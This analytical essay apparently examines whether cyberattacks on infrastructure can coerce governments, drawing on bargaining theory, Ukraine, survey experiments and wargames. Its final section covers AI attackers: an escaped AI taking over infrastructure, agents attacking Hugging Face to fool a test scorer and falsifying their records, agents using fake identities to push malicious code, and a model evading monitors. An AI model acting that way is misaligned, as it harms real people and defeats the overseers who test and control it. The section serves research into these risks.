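Hackers have particular trouble making such a promise. Nobody can show that they have given up their last hidden way into a network, whereas satellites can confirm that warships have ended a blockade. Gomez adds that spying and sabotage require similar tools. A government that has made a concession and later finds Russian or Chinese malware in a power company cannot easily tell whether the malware is for routine espionage or another attack. Such discoveries are likely, because few states would agree to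 stop spying altogether.

A powerful attacker can find it even harder to reassure a weak victim, because it can easily return with new demands. If conceding makes a country look like an easy target, c may be as high as r. The right-hand side of the formula is then zero, so no concession is worth making, however much damage the hackers could do.

The target's promises are unreliable too. Gartzke expects targets to go back on their concessions once they have found and fixed the weakness. Sony's reversal was a little like this, although public criticism was probably a bigger reason for it than better security. An attacker who expects a reversal may demand something the target can't take back, such as territory. But the target then loses more by conceding, so it is more likely to refuse.

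### Speed, intensity and control

Maschmeyer attributes the disappointing results of Russian hacking in Ukraine to a "subversive trilemma", which concerns what attackers can do rather than how they bargain. Maschmeyer compares hackers to spies who infiltrate an institution and turn it against its owners. This kind of subversion requires few resources because attackers use the victim's own systems. But they have to learn how those systems work without being noticed, and discovery usually ends the operation.

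He measures speed, intensity and control. Speed is the time between starting an operation and producing an effect. Intensity combines the severity of the harm to each target with the number of targets. Control covers both the hacked computers and the consequences of manipulating them.

Attackers who hurry have less time to study the system, so they make more mistakes and are easier to catch. To do more harm, they have to enter more computers or better-guarded ones, which takes time and gives more people a chance to notice them. Malware that spreads by itself can reach many victims quickly, but its makers may not be able to predict where it will go. Robert Morris designed his worm as a harmless tool for mapping networks, but it disrupted much of the early internet in 1988. Attackers who want more control need longer to prepare and often have to settle for fewer targets.

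A hastily prepared cyberattack can leave its target able to recover quickly, as happened before Ukraine's 2014 presidential election. Ukraine called the election unexpectedly in March, and hackers broke into the Central Election Commission soon afterwards. On 21 May they disrupted its computers, and two days later a group linked to the GRU claimed to have destroyed its network. But the hackers had overlooked the commission's backups, so staff restored the system within about 20 hours and the vote went ahead on 25 May.

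The trilemma makes coercion harder. A slow operation may not be ready during a crisis, which lowers r, and a mild one lowers D. An attacker with poor control may hit the wrong victims or be unable to stop the attack, so the target gains less by complying.

Maschmeyer says the theory would be undermined by operations that were fast, intense and well controlled at once, or by attackers who improved in all three respects together. He found neither among five Russian operations against Ukraine. This was a fairly demanding test because the attackers knew the language, Russian spies had penetrated Ukrainian institutions, and much Ukrainian industry ran on Russian technology. But five operations by one country against another are a small sample, and none of them tested his prediction that greater speed alone reduces both intensity and control.

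The second blackout also fits Maschmeyer's argument poorly. He counts it as more intense than the first because the malware could have caused lasting damage, but by his own account its actual effects were milder. Judged by results, the hackers took longer and achieved less, which looks more like a failure than a trade-off. He also allows for "unicorn" operations by exceptionally skilled and lucky attackers. He could attribute a single success that broke the rule to luck, so critics would need several to refute him.

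Experience and inside help ease the trilemma because part of the slow work is already done. Before its 2022 attack on circuit breakers, Sandworm had years of experience with similar software, and the hackers who disrupted Ukrtelecom that spring had an employee's login details. Maschmeyer thinks cyber operations are most useful when states combine them with traditional subversion, such as using human agents.

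### Healey's objections

Healey (2022), in *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"*, agrees that these trade-offs are real. He made a similar observation in 2013, that cyber incidents had so far been either "widespread but fleeting, or persistent but narrowly focused". But he thinks Maschmeyer draws the wrong conclusions from the trade-offs.

One of his objections is that the trade-offs are not unique to subversion. American commanders planning daytime bombing raids on Germany in the Second World War also had to balance speed, intensity and control. This is a serious problem for anyone who uses the trilemma to explain why hacking coerces less well than bombing. If both involve the same trade-offs, the difference must come from how severe the trade-offs are in each case, or from something else, such as how easily the victim can repair the damage.

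Healey would also add secrecy as a fourth variable, because attackers choose how much of it they need. The teams behind Stuxnet worked hard to stay hidden. Chinese hackers who broke into more than 30,000 Microsoft Exchange email servers cared little about being noticed, so they could move quickly. Maschmeyer treats secrecy as necessary for every such operation, which makes it harder for him to explain attackers who do without it.

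The objection that matters most for coercion is about attacks that reach many victims through one piece of software. Russian spies gained access to 18,000 organisations through the American software company SolarWinds and exploited more than a hundred of them. Healey points out that the most successful operations in Maschmeyer's work, NotPetya and the Viasat hack, were of this type. He imagines Russia rebooting every computer it had reached through SolarWinds just after Putin gave a speech warning the United States to back down.

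The threat in Healey's example would be much clearer than any Russia has made with hackers. Washington would know who was responsible and roughly what they wanted, and would have seen proof of large-scale access. But the victims would start removing the malware the same day. Whether the threat survived would depend on how quickly thousands of organisations could remove it, and some might take months. The example therefore weakens the revelation problem considerably, but it doesn't make a promise to stop more believable.

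### Campaigns that need no concession

Cyber persistence theory holds that states gain from hacking mainly by continuously exploiting each other's weaknesses, not by making threats. In Michael Fischerkeller's version, as summarised by Lonergan (2022), rivals' networks are in "constant contact", which makes deterrence unworkable, so a state should keep operating in cyberspace to shape it in its favour. Through repeated encounters, rivals gradually learn what each will tolerate and settle into an "agreed competition". Harknett and Smeets' argument about long campaigns and the balance of power belongs to the same school.

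Persistence theorists can accept that cyber coercion is weak. According to *The Misleading Analogy of Cyberwar* (2026), from the Thai Ministry of Foreign Affairs, they hold that cyberspace rewards exploitation rather than coercion. A state that steals a weapon design does not need its victim to agree to anything, so none of the terms in the formula matter.

A separate claim is that many small attacks add up to coercion. Healey complains that researchers can miss this cumulative effect because they judge attacks one at a time. In the example, the threat of a similar attack every year for ten years would justify a concession of up to 1 percent of a year's GDP, ten times the original limit. But this assumes that the defenders don't learn from earlier attacks. If better defences halve the damage each year, the limit stays below 0.2 percent, however long the campaign lasts.

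Ukraine's experience is also evidence against the idea that the effects of cyberattacks accumulate. Wilde describes nearly a decade of disruptive Russian attacks meant to wear down Ukraine's political will, after which Russia resorted to invasion. Persistence theorists could answer that Russia gathered useful intelligence in those years. Maschmeyer partly agrees with them, because he thinks cyber operations are relatively likely to succeed in a long, low-stakes rivalry between a strong state and a weak one. But he expects success to take decades, and by then it would be hard to tell how much the hacking had contributed.

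### The blackout nobody has attempted

No state has yet tried to black out an entire country for weeks by hacking. Healey suspects that past cyberattacks look weak partly because governments held back, and he warned in 2022 that Russia and others might become less restrained.

A large enough attack would give the target reason to concede. If D were 10 percent of GDP and the probabilities stayed the same, the target should be willing to give up as much as 2 percent of GDP. Many governments would consider a trade concession or the release of a few prisoners a much smaller loss than that.

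A long national blackout would kill people, and the victim might respond with military force. A government could therefore doubt that an attacker would carry out a threat to cause one, unless the attacker was already at war or had little left to lose. An attacker desperate enough to black out a country is also likely to demand more than the release of a few prisoners.

Restraint is also a poor explanation for the limited damage from cyberattacks in the war in Ukraine. Russia has had little reason to spare Ukrainian civilians since 2022, and Sandworm tried to cut off their electricity, but it caused far less damage than Russian missiles did. Its hackers may have found a bigger attack too difficult, or their superiors may have seen no need for one when missiles were available.

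### Which obstacles could shrink

Some of these obstacles are technical. Hackers could do more lasting damage if they learned to destroy equipment that takes months to replace. Maschmeyer expects that simpler, more standardised industrial systems and the spread of internet-connected devices could make physical effects easier to produce on a large scale. Finding flaws faster, perhaps with AI, could shorten preparation and reduce what attackers lose when an attack reveals a flaw.

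The other weaknesses are bargaining problems that better malware does not solve. It does not reduce the value of what the target has to give up, make the attacker's demands clearer, or make a promise more believable. Attribution is partly the attacker's choice, since hackers can identify themselves if their government is willing to risk retaliation. *Bureaucracy and Cyber Coercion* (Jost, 2024) also gives some reason not to concentrate on technology. Its survey experiment inside US Cyber Command found little evidence that technical differences between weapons systematically changed officials' views of coercion.

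Greater skill can leave a coercer no better off. Suppose the attackers in the original example improve enough to raise the risk of attack after a refusal from 50 to 90 percent. The same skill makes it easier for them to attack again after a concession, so the risk of that might rise from 30 to 70 percent. The difference is still 20 percentage points, so the target should still give up no more than 0.1 percent of GDP. Doubling the damage would raise that limit to 0.2 percent. If the target fully believed a promise to stop, the limit would be 0.25 percent even with the attackers' original level of skill.

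## How the public reacts to cyberattacks on infrastructure

A state that cuts off civilians' electricity may hope they will press their government to give in. But after an attack, people may want revenge, or just their electricity restored, more than they want to meet the attacker's demand. Few cyberattacks have disrupted daily life for long enough to show how the public would respond, so researchers have mostly measured reactions to hypothetical attacks.

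### How the experiments work

In a survey experiment, researchers randomly divide people into groups and show each group a different account of an attack. Everyone then answers the same questions about their emotions and what the government should do. Because the groups are random, clear differences between their average answers probably come from the accounts rather than the people.

*Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation* (Shandler, Gross and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment run in October 2018 with 607 Americans, 597 Britons and 644 Israelis. Four groups each watched a different realistic television news report about an attack on a railway. In two reports, the attackers derailed a train and killed seven passengers, by hacking in one and by conventional means in the other. In the other two, they stole tens of millions of dollars from passengers' credit cards, again by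 hacking in one and by conventional means in the other. A fifth group watched no report.

In every country, all four reports left people angrier and more anxious than the group that watched nothing. *Cyberattacks, Psychological Distress, and Military Escalation* (Shandler, Gross and Canetti, 2023) argues that researchers who look only for physical destruction overlook this distress. It could help a coercer if people would accept a concession to avoid more of it.

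### Conceding, retaliating or holding back

Researchers seem almost never to have asked people whether they would concede to an attacker's demands. Shandler and colleagues asked about missile strikes, cyberattacks, sanctions and diplomatic measures. Sukin and Hedgecock (2026), in *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone*, gave 735 cadets at the US Military Academy eight choices. The cadets could pick a physical attack, a cyberattack or sanctions, each against either a state or insurgents, or they could denounce the attack or do nothing. None of these choices was a concession, and the attackers in the scenario had made no demand. People who would rather do nothing after an attack would not necessarily agree to a demand.

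Many people prefer restraint in a cyber crisis. The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018) describes a survey of 800 people from Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. About 52 percent chose to de-escalate, 30 percent chose a minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and 18 percent chose an offensive one.

Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider tested whether Americans react to the weapon used or to the damage it causes. Schneider's slides, from the research firm NSI (2018), list nine versions of an attack on an American power plant, which combined cyber, conventional and nuclear weapons with consequences such as economic losses and deaths. According to Shandler and colleagues, people were reluctant to escalate after a cyberattack even when its effects equalled those of a conventional attack. One proposed explanation is that the wish for revenge conflicts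 with a feeling that virtual attacks are less threatening.

If people feel less threatened by the hacking of a power plant than by its bombing, hacking would be safer for the attacker but not more persuasive, because the public would have less reason to want either a war or a concession.

A government under attack may also be able to satisfy people who want force by launching a minor cyberattack of its own, without giving in or going to war. In an experiment in *Cyber Conflict & Domestic Audience Costs* (Shandler 2026), participants judged a president who had used either cyber or conventional force. They considered even brief, inconsequential cyberattacks forceful enough to make good on a threat.

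### When an attack kills people

Shandler and colleagues found what they call a lethality threshold. People who saw hackers derail a train supported retaliation about as strongly as those who saw a conventional attack derail one. Support was about 0.4 points lower, on a six-point scale, among those who saw hackers steal money. The difference is modest, since each step to the right on a seven-point political scale raised support by 0.2 to 0.3 points.

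The British and Israeli participants accounted for most of the difference. Among the Americans, the type of attack did not affect support for retaliation, which is hard to reconcile with Kreps and Schneider's results. *Responding to uncertainty* (Hedgecock and Sukin, 2023) contradicts the threshold more directly, because it found high support for retaliation whatever the scale of the attack.

The railway experiment is also an imperfect test of whether deaths matter, because a derailment and a credit card theft differ in more than the number of deaths. Neither is much like a blackout. A week without heating might anger people far more than a theft, even if nobody died.

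Shandler and colleagues also tested whether anger explained the demand for retaliation, using two equations:

M = α₁ + λ₁T + β₁x + e₁

Y = α₂ + λ₂T + γM + β₂x + e₂

People who watched an attack were angrier than those who watched nothing, and angrier people supported retaliation more. Multiplying the increase in anger by the extra support associated with each point of anger gives the effect of watching an attack that runs through anger. After accounting for characteristics such as age and political views, this effect was 0.10 points for cyberattacks and 0.11 for conventional ones. The researchers concluded that anxiety and a sense of threat did not play the same role.

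These effects are small, and watching a report of an attack did not increase support for retaliation overall. People who watched no report supported retaliation as strongly as those who watched reports of deadly attacks. A follow-up with 737 people suggested that this was because people who had seen no report imagined an attack with many casualties. The researchers also could not assign anger at random, and people who anger easily may favour retaliation anyway. However, their checks suggest that such a hidden influence would have to be implausibly large to explain the result.

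Still, the finding is unfavorable for a coercer, who needs people to fear the next attack rather than be angry about the last one. It also resembles Pape's finding about bombing. If the lethality threshold is real, an attacker who kills people to increase fear will mainly increase the demand for revenge.

### Doubt about the attacker

Hedgecock and Sukin concluded that support for retaliation depended more on how covert the attack was than on the weapon used or the damage done. Covertness here means how certain the attribution was and when it was made.

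Uncertainty about who carried out an attack generally seems to reduce public support for retaliation. Jardine and Porter (2020), cited by Shandler and colleagues, found that the reduction was severe. Kreps and Das (2017), also cited by Shandler and colleagues, found that agreement between the two main American parties about who was responsible could offset some of it. Leal and Musgrave, cited by Sukin and Hedgecock, found Americans more willing to retaliate against a state or terrorist organisation than against unaffiliated individuals.

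In the railway experiment, many people wanted retaliation when passengers died, even though nobody had identified the hackers. Shandler and colleagues point to research suggesting that angry people may want to punish someone even when unsure who is guilty. Anonymity may therefore protect an attacker less than it seems, and it could also lead a government to punish the wrong country.

Sukin and Hedgecock distinguish doubt about who was responsible for an attack from deniability. A state can deny an attack even when everyone knows it was responsible, for example by working through an armed group. The cadets in their study read about an attack in Somalia whose casualties were four American soldiers and eight civilians. The scenario varied whether it was an armed attack or a cyberattack, and whether the attackers were Iran's army, insurgents backed by Iran, or insurgents with no named sponsor.

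In Sukin and Hedgecock's study, 40.7 percent of the cadets chose to escalate after a cyberattack, compared with 5.0 percent after an armed attack. The study counted a response as escalation if it moved from hacking to physical force, or from targeting insurgents to targeting the state behind them. Cadets responding to an armed attack therefore had fewer ways to escalate, which accounts for part of the gap. When the attackers were insurgents with Iranian backing, 54 percent escalated after a cyberattack and 9 percent after an armed one. That difference is 45 percentage points, compared with the 14 points that random answers would have produced.

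Cadets who read about a cyberattack also responded more mildly. They were about 8 percentage points less likely to choose a physical attack on a state. Deniability helped Iran too. When its army was responsible, 27 percent of cadets wanted to attack Iran physically, but only 7 percent did when insurgents with Iranian backing were responsible. Still, a third of the cadets who read about a cyberattack wanted to respond with physical force against somebody.

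The cadets are more hawkish than civilians, and the victims in their scenario were soldiers abroad rather than families without electricity, but their reasoning is still relevant to coercion. Many wrote about proportion and about preventing the next attack, and one objected that doing nothing "lets them think it's okay to do it again." Someone who objects to inaction for this reason would presumably object even more to a concession.

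### Anger at one's own government

Cyberattacks may also turn people against their own leaders. *The Insidious Political Consequences of Cyberattacks* (Shandler, Dor and Canetti, 2022) lists a loss of trust in government among the effects, along with demands for military action and acceptance of fewer civil liberties. A government that has lost its citizens' trust may find it harder to ask them to endure more attacks, but also harder to persuade them that a concession is wise.

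*Exposure to indirect terrorism and support for violence* (Mukherjee, Ben Israel and Canetti, 2026) describes an August 2021 experiment with 639 Jewish Israelis, some of whom watched a 30-second video in which Hamas threatened either Israel or individual Jews. The videos increased support for violence against Israeli politicians, particularly when the threat was to the country, and anger again appeared to be the main reason.

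The experiment provides little evidence about attacks on infrastructure, because the participants watched threats like those that circulate online and nobody hacked anything. But it suggests that people may blame their leaders for failing to protect them. That blame would help a coercer only if they wanted leaders who would give in, and they might well prefer tougher ones.

### Blackouts and unrest

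Real blackouts offer some evidence that surveys can't. *Lights Out* (Johansmeyer, 2025) looks at whether large power cuts cause riots. The 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States and Canada cut off about 50 million people, many of them for more than a day. New York's subway stopped, but there was little looting and no civil unrest. After Hurricane Ida in 2021, more than a million households in Louisiana lost power, and many were without it for over a week. At least 80 people died as a result of the storm, some from the heat, but again there was no unrest.

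The 1977 New York blackout is the famous exception. It lasted 25 hours, and by one estimate up to 80 percent of the economic damage came from the unrest rather than the blackout itself. A similar blackout in 1965 had passed peacefully, and Johansmeyer attributes the difference to grievances that existed before the 1977 blackout.

It is unclear how rare such unrest is. Johansmeyer counts 22 cases of unrest after disasters worldwide since 1970, while two earlier studies counted 176 and 225. He knows of no comparable riot since New York's in 1977, but looters ransacked hundreds of shops in Maracaibo, Venezuela, during the national blackout of March 2019. Venezuela's economy had already collapsed, which fits his point about grievances. The looting did not force Maduro from office.

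The 2021 hack of Iran's petrol stations was not followed by major unrest, which suggests that grievances alone are not enough for a cyberattack to cause it. Johansmeyer notes that highly repressive governments tend to suppress unrest, while open democracies give people other ways to complain. He expects the risk of unrest to be greatest in countries between the two.

Johansmeyer's comparison is good evidence against the idea that a blackout of a day or two will make a society collapse, but it is weaker evidence about coercion. A hurricane caused the power cut in Louisiana, so no concession could have ended it, whereas people might blame a government that could restore electricity by releasing a prisoner. They could also press for a concession through elections or peaceful protests, which Johansmeyer does not count as unrest.

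### How officials and experts react in wargames

In a wargame, players act as governments and respond to a developing crisis. The Monkey Cage article describes one in which the players representing Beijing preferred to wait, gather intelligence and lobby diplomatically rather than launch offensive cyber operations. Sukin and Hedgecock cite another, at the US Naval War College, in which officers used cyber operations cautiously because they feared retaliation.

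In *What do we know about cyber escalation?*, Jensen and Valeriano (2019) conclude from simulations and surveys that cyber operations offer governments an "offramp", a way to respond to a crisis without military force. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation that advises the US government, discusses their claim and calls for more rigour in judging how effective cyber capabilities are in crises.

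Players in wargames may not understand what an attacker is trying to tell them. Schneider's slides report no evidence from wargames that cyber operations are an effective signal, partly because people struggle to connect a hack with its effect. *The cyber spiral?*, a Stanford dissertation, found that players often misjudged each other and underestimated their opponents' resolve more often than they overestimated it. Moves that scholars would call signals rarely changed players' minds. In separate survey experiments, experienced practitioners thought cyber operations had many features of a signal but were much less escalatory than conventional actions, so an official may recognise a hack as a message and still not take it very seriously.

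Experts nevertheless expect adversaries to keep trying. *Eroding Trust In Government* (2024) draws on six exercises with more than 50 specialists and a survey of over 1,000 Americans. Both the specialists and the survey respondents expected attacks on government services, infrastructure and public trust. Attackers may well choose these targets, but the findings don't show whether disrupting them would win concessions.

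Wargame players, like survey respondents, know that the scenario won't leave anyone without heat. They also don't have to face voters or live with the consequences of a bad decision, which could make them either bolder or more cautious than real ministers.

### From opinion to policy

People who answer a survey after a short news report about an attack usually have heat, light and a working phone. Their anger might fade within a day, while a long blackout could leave them exhausted enough to accept terms they would have rejected at first. Ukrainian wartime polls are better evidence of endurance, but the respondents were resisting an invasion. Their answers are weak evidence of whether people would put up with months of power cuts to avoid a minor concession.

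Most of the experiments also took place in the United States, Britain and Israel, which have strong armed forces and either nuclear weapons or nuclear-armed allies, so retaliation is a realistic choice for them. People in a small country facing a much stronger attacker might be just as angry but see less point in demanding revenge.

Governments do not always do what the public wants. Shandler and colleagues write that scholars increasingly agree that public opinion has at least a measurable influence on decisions about sustained military operations. Officials have more freedom over concessions they can make quietly, and some freedom not to retaliate. According to a summary by Georgia Tech, where Shandler works, he thinks voters "won't write a blank check" for retaliation after every attack. Albania broke off relations with Iran and Poland supported sanctions, which are much milder responses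 than the missile strikes offered as an option in some survey questions.

In a more useful experiment, researchers would tell people that hackers had cut off their city's heating and would restore it if the government met a demand. The researchers could vary the length of the outage, the size of the demand and the hackers' record of keeping promises, and give people the option to comply. They could then estimate how much disruption would make a small concession popular.

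## What would change if the attacker were an AI system

An AI system that had escaped human control would have no army, at least at first, but it could reach power companies, waterworks and banks through their networks. It might then have the same problem as Russia's hackers, who could cut off electricity in Ukraine but could not get the Ukrainian government to do what Russia wanted. AI could remove some, but probably not all, of the obstacles that have held human attackers back.

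### A takeover scenario without a demand

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise in which 50 people, about a third of them current or former officials, played the US president's senior security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the country. A week later in the scenario, the players learn that the attackers are AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little human help. Nobody controls these agents, which have spread through networks worldwide and begun taking over factories.

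The players looked for ways to shut down infected machines, restore infrastructure from backups and attack the agents. Their ideas ranged from isolating a data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Smith and colleagues record no proposal to surrender, but the players had no terms to accept because the agents had no known motive and did not communicate. The scenario assumes that the agents take what they want directly, which is brute force rather than coercion.

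The exercise suggests that an AI seeking concessions would have to convince leaders that it was not a foreign government posing as an AI. Before the players knew who was responsible, they could not settle on a response. If China had attacked, they wanted to pre-empt further Chinese moves around Taiwan, but if a rogue AI had done it, they wanted China's help in locking down networks. They thought they could not do both.

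*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) also treats the danger mainly as an emergency to contain. It warns that failures of advanced AI could disrupt essential services and calls for response plans.

### How AI agents perform in tests

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models on simulated networks. One resembles a company's office network, and another, called Cooling Tower, includes operational technology. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic, became the first to complete the office attack, which AISI thinks would take a person about 20 hours. It failed on Cooling Tower, but AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* notes that the model got stuck in the office part of that network, so the result is only weak evidence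 of its skill with industrial equipment.

A newer version of the model soon completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and the office network in 6 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* AISI had estimated in February that the length of cyber tasks AI could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and the best models that spring exceeded that trend. But the simulated networks were easier targets than a well-run utility, because AISI gave the models initial access, nobody was defending the networks, and the models were not penalized for setting off alarms.

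*PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on real industrial controllers connected to simulated physical processes. The agents were given a network connection to a controller and a harmful goal, but were not told how the controller was set up. They caused lasting harm to the simulated process in 75 of 240 runs, or 31 percent. The runs averaged about half an hour, whereas Sandworm spent months inside the Ukrainian power companies' networks before it caused the 2015 blackout. However, the agents had an easier task, because the processes were simplified and they did not have to avoid detection.

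### Preparation time, scale and lost access

The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) argues that cyberattacks played a modest role in Ukraine partly because sophisticated ones take months of planning and thousands of hours of work, and that sufficiently capable AI could remove this bottleneck. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, also expects AI to help attackers mainly by easing the shortage of experts. Attackers are also limited, he writes, by the difficulty of predicting an attack's effects and by the complicated secrecy rules that government hackers work under, and he does not expect AI to change all three limits equally. An AI acting on its own could ignore the secrecy rules.

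The effects of an attack may remain hard to predict. In 137 of Zhou and colleagues' runs, the agents changed something the process depended on, but in 62 of those they failed to cause lasting harm. In terms of Maschmeyer's trilemma, the tests are good evidence that AI increases speed and weaker evidence that it improves control.

Revealing a software flaw to prove that a threat is real would be a serious sacrifice for most human hackers. AI could also reduce that sacrifice, because it could find another flaw. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which the company's model looked for unknown flaws in widely used software, supervised by human experts who gave it no ideas. The model built a working attack on a web browser in 29 hours, and adapted it to the official release, which had stronger protections, in another 12.

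But a browser flaw does not by itself give an attacker control of a substation. Irregular, a security company that also tested the model, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. An AI that lost access to a power company would still have to find another way in and learn the company's systems without being noticed.

### The same tools for defenders

After its tests, OpenAI had the model write reports and patches for the flaws it had found, and told the software's makers about the flaws. AISI has used AI models to check its own research platform, and reports that several of them found and exploited critical flaws that its engineers had not known about and have since fixed.

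The engineers still had to separate real flaws from false alarms. Digital Watch's *UK evaluates frontier AI for operational cybersecurity applications* describes a British government trial of AI for cyber defence in which staff also had to confirm what the AI found, decide what mattered most and manage the repairs. Managing repairs is harder for utilities than for most companies, because they often cannot install an update without interrupting the equipment that supplies their customers.

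WaterISAC's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5* told American water utilities in June 2026 that the time to deal with flaws was shrinking. BankInfoSecurity's *Mythos Shutdown Contains a Message* reported the same month that experts had told industrial companies that attackers do not need the most capable AI. Many attackers can break in through weaknesses that owners already know about. AI will therefore probably help attackers most against small utilities with few security staff, at least for the next few years. Large grid operators can afford to use AI for their own defence, and each flaw they fix makes a threat against them less persuasive.

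### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company with a platform for sharing AI models. The test measured how well the agents could turn known software flaws into working attacks, and OpenAI had unintentionally given some of them impossible tasks. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 joined the attack, according to Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI investigating.

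The agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored so that they could fool the scorer. They could already produce the right answers, but wrongly expected the scorer to check how they had found them. The investigators describe no ransom demand or political aim, and the attack was closer to burglary than to extortion. Hugging Face could not have given the agents what they were looking for by changing its behaviour, and a demand would have exposed their cheating.

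It is still relevant to coercion because it shows that AI agents can organise a large attack without human direction. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, divided up the work, and agreed on ways to tell each other to wait or stop. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Sandworm, by contrast, seems to have had trouble coordinating its attacks on the office computers and the control system of a single Ukrainian organisation in 2022.

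A smaller incident later that month came closer to coercion. AISI reports that during 122 test runs of seven models, some agents began acting against real people and organisations on the internet. *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports that they tried to insert malicious code into a publicly developed program and invented online identities to pressure its maintainer into approving the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. These accounts mention no threat, so this was probably deception rather than coercion.

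### Repairs by hand and demands in writing

Engineers in Ukraine ended the blackouts of 2015 and 2016 by switching to manual control. Staff could still do this against more capable hackers, as long as the equipment worked and they knew how to run it by hand. But each repair crew can be in only one place at a time. If an AI shut down hundreds of substations at once, some areas would wait much longer for power than the few hours Ukrainians did. Crews also need phones, and players in one of the RAND sessions thought rogue agents would probably have compromised much of the telecommunications network.

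An AI would have its own reason to limit a blackout, because the computers it runs on need electricity. Data centres have backup generators, but a long national blackout could exhaust their fuel and shut those computers down. Leaders might therefore doubt a threat to cut off the whole country. A threat against regions where the AI had no computers would be more believable.

An AI attacker could state its demands precisely and fluently in most languages, set a deadline and answer questions, which Sandworm never did. It could also negotiate with thousands of companies at the same time. The record suggests that small, private demands on companies succeed much more often than political demands on governments, so extorting companies may be the most realistic way for an AI to gain something by coercion. It could pose as an ordinary ransomware gang and collect money without any victim knowing it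 was an AI.

A government would find a demand much harder to meet if complying threatened human control. Suppose an AI told a country to leave certain data centres running. Complying might do little direct harm, but it would protect an attacker that could use the time to become stronger, so the government would be conceding a great deal.

### Could an AI promise to stop?

Coercion also depends on whether the target expects conceding to make another attack less likely. Suppose another attack would cost a country 10 percent of its annual GDP and is 90 percent likely if the country refuses. If conceding lowered the risk to 10 percent, the country could reasonably give up as much as 8 percent of GDP. If the risk stayed at 90 percent, it should give up nothing. An AI attacker's hacking skill could therefore matter less than whether the target believed its promise to stop.

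In principle, an AI could offer better evidence of its intentions than a state could. Researchers could study a copy of the AI and test how it behaves after people concede, whereas nobody can examine a president's mind. The AI might also let researchers monitor its reasoning.

These assurances would be weak today. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to carry out sabotage. In about 7 percent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated from the Hugging Face incident, agents falsified parts of the record of what they did. Even cooperative testing can give conflicting results. OpenAI says Astra is better than its predecessor at staying within its authority, but AISI found that in simulations Astra carried out unauthorised attacks through software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

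An AI's promises would also have to cover its copies. People could not easily check that it had deleted every hidden copy, just as a state cannot prove that it has given up all its access to a network. And a promise by one AI would not bind another. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, completed AISI's simulated office attack in one of 10 attempts, and that its maker later released it for others to run on their own computers. But the Hugging Face agents cooperated closely, so a group of copies with the same goal might be able to keep a bargain.

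AI attackers might also fail to stop once they had what they wanted. Cotra said the agents kept coordinating even after they had found the answers, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026).

For now, an AI's promise to stop its attacks would probably be less credible than a state's. A state has territory, trade and a reputation to lose if it breaks its word. An AI that needed people to run power plants and make computer chips would also have some reason to keep a bargain, but that reason would weaken as the AI gained control of factories and robots. Leaders could foresee this, and would be unwise to concede anything that made the AI less dependent on people. No published experiment seems to have tested whether people would believe an AI's promise to stop.

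### Disabling a society instead of coercing it

Past attackers had reasons to hold back. States feared retaliation or wanted to save their best access for a war, and criminals such as DarkSide did not want the attention that a fuel shortage brought. Sanctions and indictments might not deter an AI, and it might expect people to try to shut it down whatever it did. The damage human hackers have done so far is therefore a poor guide to the most an AI could do.

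An AI might also not need people to obey it. If it wanted to stop them from interfering with it, it could try to disable their communications, power and transport for long enough to take what it needed, as the agents in the RAND scenario began to do. Such a plan wouldn't rely on concessions, so their rarity is no evidence that it would fail. Its success would depend on how long hacking could keep essential services down, and the blackouts known to have been caused by hacking alone have lasted only hours.

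Ukraine's experience is some evidence that societies are hard to disable. It has kept fighting through years of missile strikes that did far more damage to its power system than any cyberattack has. But it has received equipment, money and electricity from countries whose own grids were working, and an AI that attacked grids everywhere at once could leave few countries able to help.
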